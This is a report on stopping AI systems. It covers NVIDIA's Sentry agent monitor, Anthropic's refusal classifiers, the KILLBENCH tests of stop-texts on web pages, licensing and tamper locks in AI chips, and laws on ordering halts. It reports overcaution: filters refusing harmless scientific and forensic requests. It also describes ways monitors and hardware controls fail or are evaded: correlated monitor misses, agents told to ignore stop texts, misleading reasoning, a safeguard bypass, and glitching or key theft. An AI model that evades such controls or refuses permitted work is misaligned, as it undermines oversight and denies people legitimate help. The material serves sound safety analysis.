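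NVIDIA's Sentry runs on the company's BlueField-4 processor, which sits on the only path between the agent and the AI model that does its reasoning. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how Sentry combines fixed rules, AI models that classify the agent's messages, and direct inspection of the memory in which the agent runs. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. Separate hardware enforces the software's decisions, so an agent that has taken over its own machine should still be unable to switch Sentry off.

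The millisecond figure measures only how fast Sentry acts after deciding that something is wrong. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a false-trip rate or a detection rate for Sentry. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, calls it a safety net and points out that it enforces boundaries set in advance. Sentry may therefore miss harm that an agent does within its permissions.

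The memory monitor's design suggests some likely causes of false trips. NVIDIA explains that the monitor compares running programs with an expected profile, because copies of the same software should behave alike. It looks for signs such as an unapproved program or someone opening a command shell (a window for typing instructions directly to the computer). This works well for a service that does the same thing all day, but a coding agent may open a shell and run new programs in its ordinary work. A routine software update also changes the digital fingerprint that the monitor checks. Either could stop a harmless agent if the operator has set such mismatches to trigger a halt. The monitor separates "events", which are for information, from "alerts", which call for investigation, so an operator doesn't have to halt on every mismatch.

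### From one answer to a whole account

These systems stop very different things, so their error rates are hard to compare directly.

| What stops | Example | Who or what decides | Likely cost of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Anthropic's classifiers | Software | The user rephrases or goes without |
| One action | OpenShell | Software, using the operator's rules | The agent waits or finds another way |
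| One agent | Sentry | Software, enforced by separate hardware | Unfinished work, perhaps hours of it |
| A training run or evaluation | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Staff, with a pause as the default | Idle chips and delayed research |
| Anything from one request to a company's whole account | MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | A person's order | Up to everything that the company's agents were doing |

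None of these is a purely physical trip or relies on fixed hardware logic alone.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for stronger security. People ordered these pauses in response to real danger, so they were not false trips. But a mistaken halt of the same breadth would also stop a great deal of research, and restarting it could take much longer than finding the mistake.

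OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the incident. These estimates exclude the cost of the delay.

A broad halt also trips more often if an alert on any one of the attempts it covers can trigger it. Suppose a training run contains 10,000 agent attempts an hour, and a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert on 1 in 100,000. Stopping only the attempt concerned would lose almost nothing, but stopping the whole run on each alert would halt training about every ten hours. To keep false halts to one a month, the monitor's error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 7 million attempts.

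Stopping a whole service multiplies the loss again, and a bad restart can add to it, as in OpenAI's March 2026 outage.

A single blocked answer usually does little harm, but one that delays people trying to contain a break-in is far more harmful. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports NVIDIA's complaint that closed AI services restricted part of the forensic investigation into the Hugging Face breach because their safeguards could not distinguish defensive analysis from an attack. NVIDIA supports open models and used the case to argue for them. The report does not say how much time the investigators lost.

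### What Anthropic's filter refuses

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor that adds much less to computing costs.

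The new filter works in two stages. While the model writes its answer, a simple mathematical test called a linear probe uses the model's internal activity to score how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word should not cause a refusal. If the average passes a threshold, a separate AI model also scores the exchange, and the filter blocks or allows it based on a weighted combination of the two scores.

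In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would get a second look and 500 would end in refusal. Anthropic explains that many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a further check instead of a refusal. But the second stage cannot catch anything the first doesn't pass on.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including their own version of the previous generation.

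| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One model that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two such models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

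The improvement in false refusals is smaller in this table than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. Here the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so the final system cut refusals by about a third, and two of the other designs refused even fewer. The clearest gain is in the amount of computation needed. If the previous generation added about 23%, the new filter adds less than 1%.

The evidence on missed trips is weaker because it rests on only a few discoveries. Even if the new filter were no better than the previous generation, there would be about a 12% chance that testers would find at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since testers learn from one attempt to the next.

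The 0.05% counts everything the filter would have refused, including any genuine requests for help with weapons, so it is not exactly a false-trip rate. Such requests are probably so rare that most of the refusals would have been false. The filter ran alongside the live service from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording what it would have done without blocking anyone.

Some users can face a much higher refusal rate than the average of 1 in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate models did. If chemists and biologists sent 2% of all requests but received half of the refusals, the filter would refuse 1 in 80 of their requests and about 1 in 3,900 of everyone else's.

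The rate of false halts also rises if one refusal ends a long task. An agent that makes 200 exchanges, each with a 0.05% chance of a false refusal, has almost a 10% chance of at least one. False refusals tend to cluster in certain subjects, so fewer than 10% of tasks would fail, but some kinds of task would fail repeatedly. A filter that works well in chat may therefore be a poor trigger for halting agents.

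### Stop signs that stop everyone

A website owner might also want to stop someone else's malicious agent. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a web page could do this. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests and 250 harmless tasks for agents that browse the web. The harmful requests include collecting personal data and scanning a site for security flaws.

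Lee and colleagues placed one of four texts in the second page that each agent opened. The first was a direct command to stop, the second was a legal warning citing computer misuse laws, and the third was a string of characters optimised to make a model refuse. For the fourth, called AutoGuard, an algorithm searched for wording that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate.

The results below are for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only model that Lee and colleagues tested on the harmless tasks.

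| Text on the page | Malicious runs that stopped on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Every text disrupted harmless agents. Of the three that stopped many malicious runs, AutoGuard disrupted harmless agents the least, but it still reduced their successes by almost three quarters. The optimised characters disrupted harmless agents less, mainly because they had little effect on any agent.

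The middle column understates how well the texts stop agents, because it includes runs in which the model refused the harmful request before reaching the page. Among malicious runs by the standard text-only agent that did reach the page, the direct command stopped 97%. It also eliminated 99% of the successes on harmless tasks. The command therefore stops nearly every agent that reads it and barely distinguishes dangerous agents from harmless ones.

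These texts also depend on the agent's cooperation, unlike a valve or a separate processor. When the agent was instructed to ignore such messages, even AutoGuard stopped only about 16% of the malicious runs that reached it. Averaged over the four texts, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of the runs that reached the page, but Google's Gemma 4 stopped in only 9%.

Lee and colleagues ran each test once and made sure that every agent that got far enough saw the text. A real website could not guarantee this. They suggest placing such texts only where the most harm is possible, for example on payment pages, account settings and bulk downloads. This would not stop agents that are just reading, but it would still stop a legitimate shopping agent at the checkout, where its owner most needs it to work.

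### A million sessions a day

Suppose a developer monitors a million agent sessions a day and one of them is dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly halts 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it makes 0.9 correct halts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 halt in 1,000 is correct.

By the cost rule described earlier, the halt is worth having only if

0.9 × cost of a miss > 1,000 × cost of a false halt

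For the monitor to be worth running, a miss must therefore cost more than about 1,100 times as much as a false halt. If a false halt wastes $20 of work, the break-even point is about $22,000. Many security breaches cost more than that, so a monitor can still be a good investment when 999 of every 1,000 halts are false. But the developer would lose $20,000 a day to false halts, and its customers would notice them far more than the breaches the monitor prevented.

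Better detection would hardly change the required ratio. If the monitor caught 99% of dangerous sessions, the ratio would fall from about 1,100 to 1,000. Halving the false positives instead would lower it to about 560.

The base rate matters just as much, and it is the number developers know least about. If there are 100 dangerous sessions a day instead of one, a miss need only be 11 times as bad as a false halt to justify the automatic halt. If there is one every hundred days, a miss must be more than 110,000 times as bad. A developer that has found no dangerous sessions cannot easily tell whether there were none or the monitor missed them.

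### Narrower halts and second checks

A narrower halt reduces the cost of each false trip. If the developer holds one risky action until someone checks it, at a cost of $1, instead of stopping the whole agent at a cost of $20, the break-even cost of a miss falls from about $22,000 to $1,100 at the same error rates. A narrow halt may prevent less harm, because the agent can try something else. But even if it prevented only 60% of dangers instead of 90%, the break-even cost would be about $1,700.

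Some products already offer such steps. TrendAI, a security company that builds on NVIDIA's hardware, lists blocking a single file, quarantining a workload's data, and a read-only mode for cases that are "suspicious but not confirmed". Read-only mode is useful when an agent might delete records, but it would not stop an agent from stealing them.

A second check reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose another monitor reviews every session the first one flags, and the system halts only if both flag the session. The second monitor also catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, false halts fall from 1,000 a day to 10, while correct halts fall from 0.9 a day to 0.81. The system is then worth having even if a miss does only about 12 times as much harm as a false halt.

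This is 2-out-of-2 voting, which as usual increases missed trips, here from 10% to 19% of dangerous sessions. Each day, the second check prevents 990 false halts and lets through an extra 0.09 dangerous sessions, so it does more harm than good if a miss is more than 11,000 times as harmful as a false halt. The second check is probably worthwhile for a halt that guards against the theft of a few customer records. If a miss could mean a large break-in at another company, the developer may do better to accept the false halts, or to pause the session while the second check runs.

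A person could do the second check, but 1,000 alerts a day would require a large staff. Under OpenAI's rule, if there were too many severe alerts for staff to clear within half an hour, the remaining ones would also cause pauses by default. The rule can work only if the automated stages remove nearly all the false alarms before anyone is paged.

### Monitors that err together

The second check in the example helps this much only if the two monitors make independent errors. If they were similar models, the second might agree with half of the first one's false alarms and 95% of its correct ones. The system would then make 500 false halts and 0.86 correct ones a day, and a miss would have to do almost 600 times as much harm as a false halt to justify halting. The second monitor would cut the ratio of false to correct halts by about half, whereas an independent one would cut it by a factor of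 90.

Two similar monitors can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers may build them from the same base model and train them on the same examples, which may not include an unusual but legitimate job. If both monitors read an agent's written reasoning, both will also be misled when that reasoning does not reflect what the agent is doing. Forlini notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals.

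Anthropic's tests of its sabotage monitor suggest how strong this effect can be. Axios reports that the company tested the monitor on the same 40 simulated attacks in each of ten trials. The monitor caught 8 of them every time and never caught 20. If all 40 had been equally easy to catch and the trials independent, at most about three would have gone undetected in all ten. The monitor evidently could not detect some of the attacks, and running it again did not help. These figures cover missed attacks, but false trips probably repeat in the same way.

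Monitors work better together when they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores on attempted attacks agreed less closely between the probe and a separate model than between two separate models. Combining the probe with a model also blocked more attacks than using two models, at the same refusal rate on ordinary chats. The probe was trained on the same kind of data, so the advantage seems to come from using the protected model's internal activity instead of its words. Sentry's fixed rules may offer a similar advantage, because checking whether a program is approved does not depend on any model's judgement of intent.

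Before relying on a second monitor to prevent false halts, a developer can run both monitors on the same stored sessions and count the harmless ones that both flag. If the second monitor flags half of the first one's false alarms, it will prevent only half of the false halts, even if it flags just 1% of ordinary sessions. Staged attacks can reveal which attacks both monitors miss, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers thought to stage.

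## How would a halt built into AI chips work, and what would a false trip cost?

In most designs for a halt built into an AI chip, the chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its licence, so a broken connection or a lost key can also stop it. A false trip does little harm if the chip works alone, but it can interrupt a training job that runs on thousands of chips. The main American bill on chip security, still under negotiation in November 2026, is about finding smuggled chips and would not require a halt.

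### Licences that run out

Sending a chip an order to stop is unreliable because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the order. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore regard a time-limited licence as the only reliable remote off-switch.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a security module on each data-centre chip to check that its firmware (built-in software) is up to date. Where the rules require it, the module would also check for a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. A chip that lost contact with the regulator would keep working until its licence expired, and a new licence would start it again.

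In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) works out a version called offline licensing, in which each licence covers an amount of computing instead of a number of days. The licence is a small file that the regulator signs with a secret key. It names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature and accepts only a serial number higher than any it has used before, so nobody can use a licence twice. It then adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for a spare licence. If there is none, it does no work until the owner supplies one.

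Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second. The owner can load the licence file onto the chip by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.

Spare licences prevent false trips, but they also delay real ones. A chip with 30 days of spare licences can keep running through a 30-day failure at the regulator's office, but it can also run for 30 days after the regulator discovers a danger and stops issuing licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

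The hardware may require long-lasting licences anyway. The safest place to record used licences is a set of one-time electronic fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. For 100 licences to last five years, each must cover about 18 days. Offline licensing could therefore make a stolen chip useless within weeks, but it would be too slow to stop an AI agent in the middle of a break-in.

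Some versions slow the chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either when a licence expires. Slowing a chip that works alone is less disruptive than stopping it. But in a training job whose chips wait for one another at every step, one chip running at a tenth of its normal speed slows all the others to about the same pace.

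### Thousands of switches in one chip

A firmware lock relies on a few points that an attacker could target. Someone with the right equipment might make the chip accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage as it checks a signature. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading up to about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and needs its own licence. To bypass the licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip.

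This is close to what process plants call 1-out-of-10,000 voting, because a single block that stops by mistake can spoil the whole computation. For the chip to trip falsely no more than once a century, each block could do so only once in a million years. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects chip makers to control this with the methods they already use for other circuits. Chip makers could also let a chip work around a few dead blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

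Power cuts are a bigger weakness. Each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip is switched on, and a new licence has to match a random number that the block has just generated. Petrie would handle network failures with licences that last for days, and with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. A power cut erases even a long licence, so if a storm cuts a data centre's power and network connection, the chips cannot restart until one of the backup routes works. The 2024 design also loses its current allowance in a power cut, but it can restart on a stored spare.

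### A processor that checks the rules

A licence settles whether a chip may run at all, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, could also limit what it does. In this design a second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. One rule might cap the total computing used to train one model. The guarantee processor would then block any operation that would exceed the cap.

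The guarantee processor can also block the chip when the owner misses a compulsory update, which Petrie and colleagues suggest might be due every three months. Losing contact with the authority therefore has no effect until the deadline passes. The owner can reverse either kind of stop by installing the update or changing the job. The same hardware could instead certify what the chip has done, without stopping anything.

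A counting error could cause a false trip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, and a cap of 4,000 would stop a job that was actually under the cap. They solve this by keeping a separate count for each chip and sending the whole list along with the data.

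Other rules need more judgement. A guarantee processor might have to infer from power use and memory patterns whether a job is the forbidden kind of training, and Petrie and Aarne expect this to produce both false trips and missed violations. A developer might not want to prove that a trip was false if that meant revealing secret work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show a different, harmless job that sets off the same check. This would prove that the check can be wrong, but the original trip could still have been correct.

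A fallback could make false trips less disruptive. When a licence or set of rules expires, the chip could revert to a limited mode that still lets approved models or small groups of chips run. Large training jobs would stop, but people using an approved AI service might not notice. But nobody can force owners to update the fallback rules, so any loophole in them may be permanent.

### An enclosure that can destroy the chip

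An owner who could open the hardware might disconnect the guarantee processor, so FlexHEG puts both chips in a sealed enclosure with tamper sensors. One type measures the electrical properties of a fine conductor wound through the walls. Drilling through the conductor changes those properties. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature.

When a sensor detects a break-in, the system erases its secret keys. It also destroys the AI chip if the designers want to prevent any further use. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy the chip, including a burst of high voltage and a layer of material that burns very hot. The mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor and works without outside contact, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

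| Design | What triggers the stop | If the chip loses contact | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | An expired licence or old firmware | It runs until the licence expires | Yes, with a new licence or an update |
| Offline licensing | An empty meter and no spare licence | It runs until the allowance and spares are gone | Yes, with a new licence |
| Embedded security blocks | An empty allowance, including after a power cut | It runs until the allowance is gone | Yes, with new licences for the blocks |
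| FlexHEG rule check | A forbidden job or a missed update | It runs until the next update is due | Yes, by changing the job or updating |
| FlexHEG tamper response | Signs of a break-in | No effect | No, if the response destroys the chip |

In a false trip of the last kind, the owner loses the chip. If an owner has 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, and each trips falsely once a century on average, the owner loses about 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting every sensor act alone, so that an attacker can't succeed by defeating just one, but this makes false trips more likely. A single fault could also trip many chips at once. For example, a failed cooling pump could heat a whole row of enclosures quickly enough to look like an attack on all of them.

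Sealing a rack of 72 chips in one enclosure, instead of sealing each chip separately, would reduce the number of false trips but not the number of chips lost. If each enclosure trips falsely once a century, 100,000 chips would have about 14 false trips a year instead of 1,000, but each trip would destroy 72 chips. Staff also could not open the rack to replace a broken chip, so it would need spares inside.

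A milder enclosure would only show inspectors that someone had opened it. That is enough to deter an owner who fears being caught, but not one who plans to break the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, although the cost per chip is hard to estimate. A destructive response could therefore ruin some honest owners' chips and still fail against the most capable attackers.

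### What one false trip a century costs

In the simplest kind of large training job, all the chips have to wait if any one of them stops. If the job uses 100,000 chips and each trips falsely once a century on average, it stops 1,000 times a year, or about 2.7 times a day. If replacing the chip and restarting from the last saved copy takes 30 minutes, the job loses nearly 6% of its time. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, each false trip wastes $100,000 of computing, which adds up to $100 million a year.

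Petrie and Aarne want false trips to be rare but do not set a rate. They roughly guess that added costs become a significant burden at 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if the project has high-level support. By that guide, one false trip per chip per century is slightly too many even if the halt is legally required. To lose only 1% of its time, the job would need each chip to trip falsely no more than once in about 570 years.

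Ordinary faults are much more frequent, however. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is about one stop for every six years of operation per chip. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day, or once every half hour. If each stop set the job back 30 minutes, it would hardly progress.

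Anyone training on that scale therefore needs a faster way to recover, which would also reduce the time lost to false trips. With a three-minute recovery, ordinary faults would take up about 10% of the job's time and false trips about 0.6%.

Fast recovery depends on having spare chips ready, because a tripped chip may have to wait for a new licence. Even if each one waited a month, only about 80 would be out of use at any time. A little over a hundred spares, or about 0.1% of the total, would normally cover them.

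Chips that answer users' questions separately lose even less work to false trips. If each false trip stops one chip for half an hour, 100,000 chips lose a total of about 1.4 chip-hours a day out of 2.4 million.

### When every licence fails at once

A fault at the licensing authority could stop every chip it covers, much as one expired certificate disabled nearly all Firefox add-ons. Spare chips would not help if they needed the same licence as the chips they replaced.

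A single training job would lose only about 0.3% of its time to a one-day licensing failure each year, far less than the 6% in the earlier example. The wider damage would be much greater, because the failure would also stop other companies' jobs and the AI services that hospitals and banks use, all on the same day. A backup model in another data centre would stop too if its chips depended on the same licensing authority.

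Renewing licences early gives some protection. If a licence lasts 30 days and the chip gets a new one after 15, the authority can be unable to issue licences for almost 15 days before any chip stops. But a deliberate halt would then take at least 15 days to stop the first chip and up to 30 to stop the last.

Losing the authority's secret key could disable the chips permanently. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the chip's circuits, so the owner cannot replace it. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the secret key, the chips would never run again. The 2024 design keeps the public key in firmware, so the manufacturer could probably send out a new one. But an attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could also change the firmware to remove the lock.

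Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies of the secret key in several places. Each extra copy makes accidental loss less likely but theft more likely, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. Using different keys for different batches of chips limits both problems. With ten equal batches, losing one key disables a tenth of the chips. Each training job should then use chips from one batch, because a job that used chips from all ten would stop if any key were lost.

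Several authorities could also share the power to issue licences. Petrie (2024) suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two thirds, so that one stolen key is not enough to issue a licence. Suppose there are three regulators and each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. If a licence needs all three signatures, the chips cannot renew their licences about 3% of the time. If it needs any two, the figure falls to about 0.03%.

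### Enforceable limits or a gift to hackers?

Supporters want limits that work without the owner's cooperation. CNAS reported in 2024 that smugglers were already getting AI chips past American export controls. Under a licensing scheme, a smuggled chip would stop when its licence ran out, unless the new owner could deceive the regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button", because governments could use it on chips they had already allowed to leave the factory.

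Guarantee processors might also make it easier for rival states to agree on limits. Without them, each state would have to trust the other's word or open its AI laboratories to foreign inspectors. Petrie and colleagues hope that a processor whose design both sides can examine could show that a state was keeping to the limits without revealing how its models work.

Licensing might let more people buy chips. CNAS argues that governments could replace broad export bans with narrower rules if they could control individual chips. A customer who would otherwise get no chips might accept ones that lose 6% of their working time.

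NVIDIA, which would have to build the halt into its products, rejected the idea in 2025. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company insists that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It objects to single-point controls and lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that NVIDIA called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Chinese regulators had summoned NVIDIA executives the week before over suspected tracking features, so the company also had a commercial reason to deny having any. (Its later product Sentry watches AI agents and does not license chips.)

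NVIDIA objects partly to switches that work without the user's knowledge, but a licensing scheme can be public. CNAS also wants licences mainly for data-centre chips, so a scanner with its own chip would keep working. The objection that licensing creates a single point of failure is harder to answer. An attacker could halt the chips without breaking into any data centre by stopping the licensing authority from issuing licences. Renewing licences early and keeping backup keys would make such an attack much harder, but early renewal also slows a deliberate halt, and each backup key is another key that could be stolen.

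A halt built into the chip would be most useful where a government cannot send anyone to the data centre. Elsewhere, officials can order the operator to switch off the power, which needs no new hardware and creates no new key for an attacker to destroy. However, the owner of a hidden data centre has plenty of time and privacy to attack the chips, so the halt is also most likely to fail there.

### How much of this exists?

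*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades how ready each measure was in 2025. Restrictions at the data-centre level received "high", meaning no technological hurdles. Restrictions through special hardware in the chip received "low", which means that a measure has no working prototype or that important aspects of it are undefined. Hardware that tracks a chip's location also received "low", while tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres both received "high".

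Some of the parts already exist. According to CNAS, companies use hardware licences in some commercial products, and leading chips have many of the security features a licensing scheme would need. Petrie notes that NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. He thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler, since the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

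CNAS (2024) also mentions a demonstration from November 2023 that used a processor's existing security module. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, built it with the security company Mithril Security. A FlexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of power use, which can help to identify what a chip is doing, but these measurements provide only the sensing part of a halt mechanism. Estimating the rate of false trips would require running the complete mechanism on many chips for a long time. If each chip tripped falsely once a century on average, a year-long test of 1,000 chips would produce about ten false trips, enough for a rough estimate.

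The proposed timetables depend on how much security the halt needs. In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before new chips with built-in FlexHEG circuits displaced older ones at the frontier of AI development. During that time, a halt in the new chips would leave many capable older chips running.

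### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check establishes roughly where a chip is. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Network delays can make a chip seem farther than it is, but never closer. Petrie and colleagues say the result is usually precise only to country level.

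This kind of check acts as a halt only if designers add a location restriction, which shuts down or limits a chip that cannot prove it is in a permitted area.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, after members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The quoted requirement does not call for the chips to stop working. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a signal from the chip or regular visits by auditors.

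In November 2026 lawmakers were considering this bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the chip security bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" inspections may give smugglers time to remove incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

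The chip industry has given conflicting answers on whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they had put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

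The harm done by a mistake depends on whether the chip only reports its location or also stops. Suppose a regulator checks a million chips every day, and 1 check in 100,000 wrongly places a chip outside the permitted area. Inspectors would then have ten false leads a day to follow up. If the chips also stop, ten of them would go out of service every day, and each could interrupt a large training job.

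A broken landmark would be worse, because it could stop every chip that depends on it. Its operator could also shut those chips down deliberately by refusing to answer them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could accept landmarks run by several states, so that no single state could do this. But a state that wanted to shelter smuggled chips might then use its own landmark to falsely confirm their locations.

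## Who may order a halt, lift it and answer for a wrong one?

No American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system, though a bill in Congress and recommendations in California would create that power. European Union law requires makers of high-risk AI to build in a way to stop it. All of these deal with stops that officials or operators order, and they cover who can order a stop in much more detail than who can lift it or who pays for a mistaken one.

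Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

### Nineteen days in June

The US government has already used its export-control powers to cause one large halt. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

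Officials pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It is therefore hard to say whether this was a false trip. The bypass was real, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it before Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. But if comparable models stayed available throughout, withdrawing these two may have prevented little harm.

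The halt was also far broader than the order, because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. The restart was more careful, with access returning in stages after evidence that the company had fixed the problem. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the restart. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

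### The proposals and the European law

The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a process. Its sponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Members of both parties have since cosponsored it, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on it.

A draft dated 13 July covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

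In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". He has since changed course. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that his executive order of 18 September told a state agency to speed up new AI oversight laws. He also asked a panel of four experts how to shut down dangerous models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the state's recommendations of 18 November, which drew on the panel's advice. Under these, companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

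That power would apply when a company refuses to act, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The recommendations are not law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it if they have "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. The closest these rules come to a fail-closed halt is Article 15, which mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust but leaves the choice to the developer. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

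| Rule | Who can order a stop | What they need to show | Who decides on a restart | Who bears the loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Commerce Department | No published standard | The government, in stages | Anthropic and its users |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of homeland security | That a "covered incident" has occurred | Not set out, apart from appeals | The company and its users, since the bill offers no compensation |
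| California recommendations | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency, which a bill would have to define | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's overseer or the organisation using it | "Reason to consider" it a risk | Not set out | Not set out |

Nothing in the table calls for an automatic trip or limits how often false trips may happen. IEC 61511, by contrast, requires each plant to set its own maximum rate of false trips.

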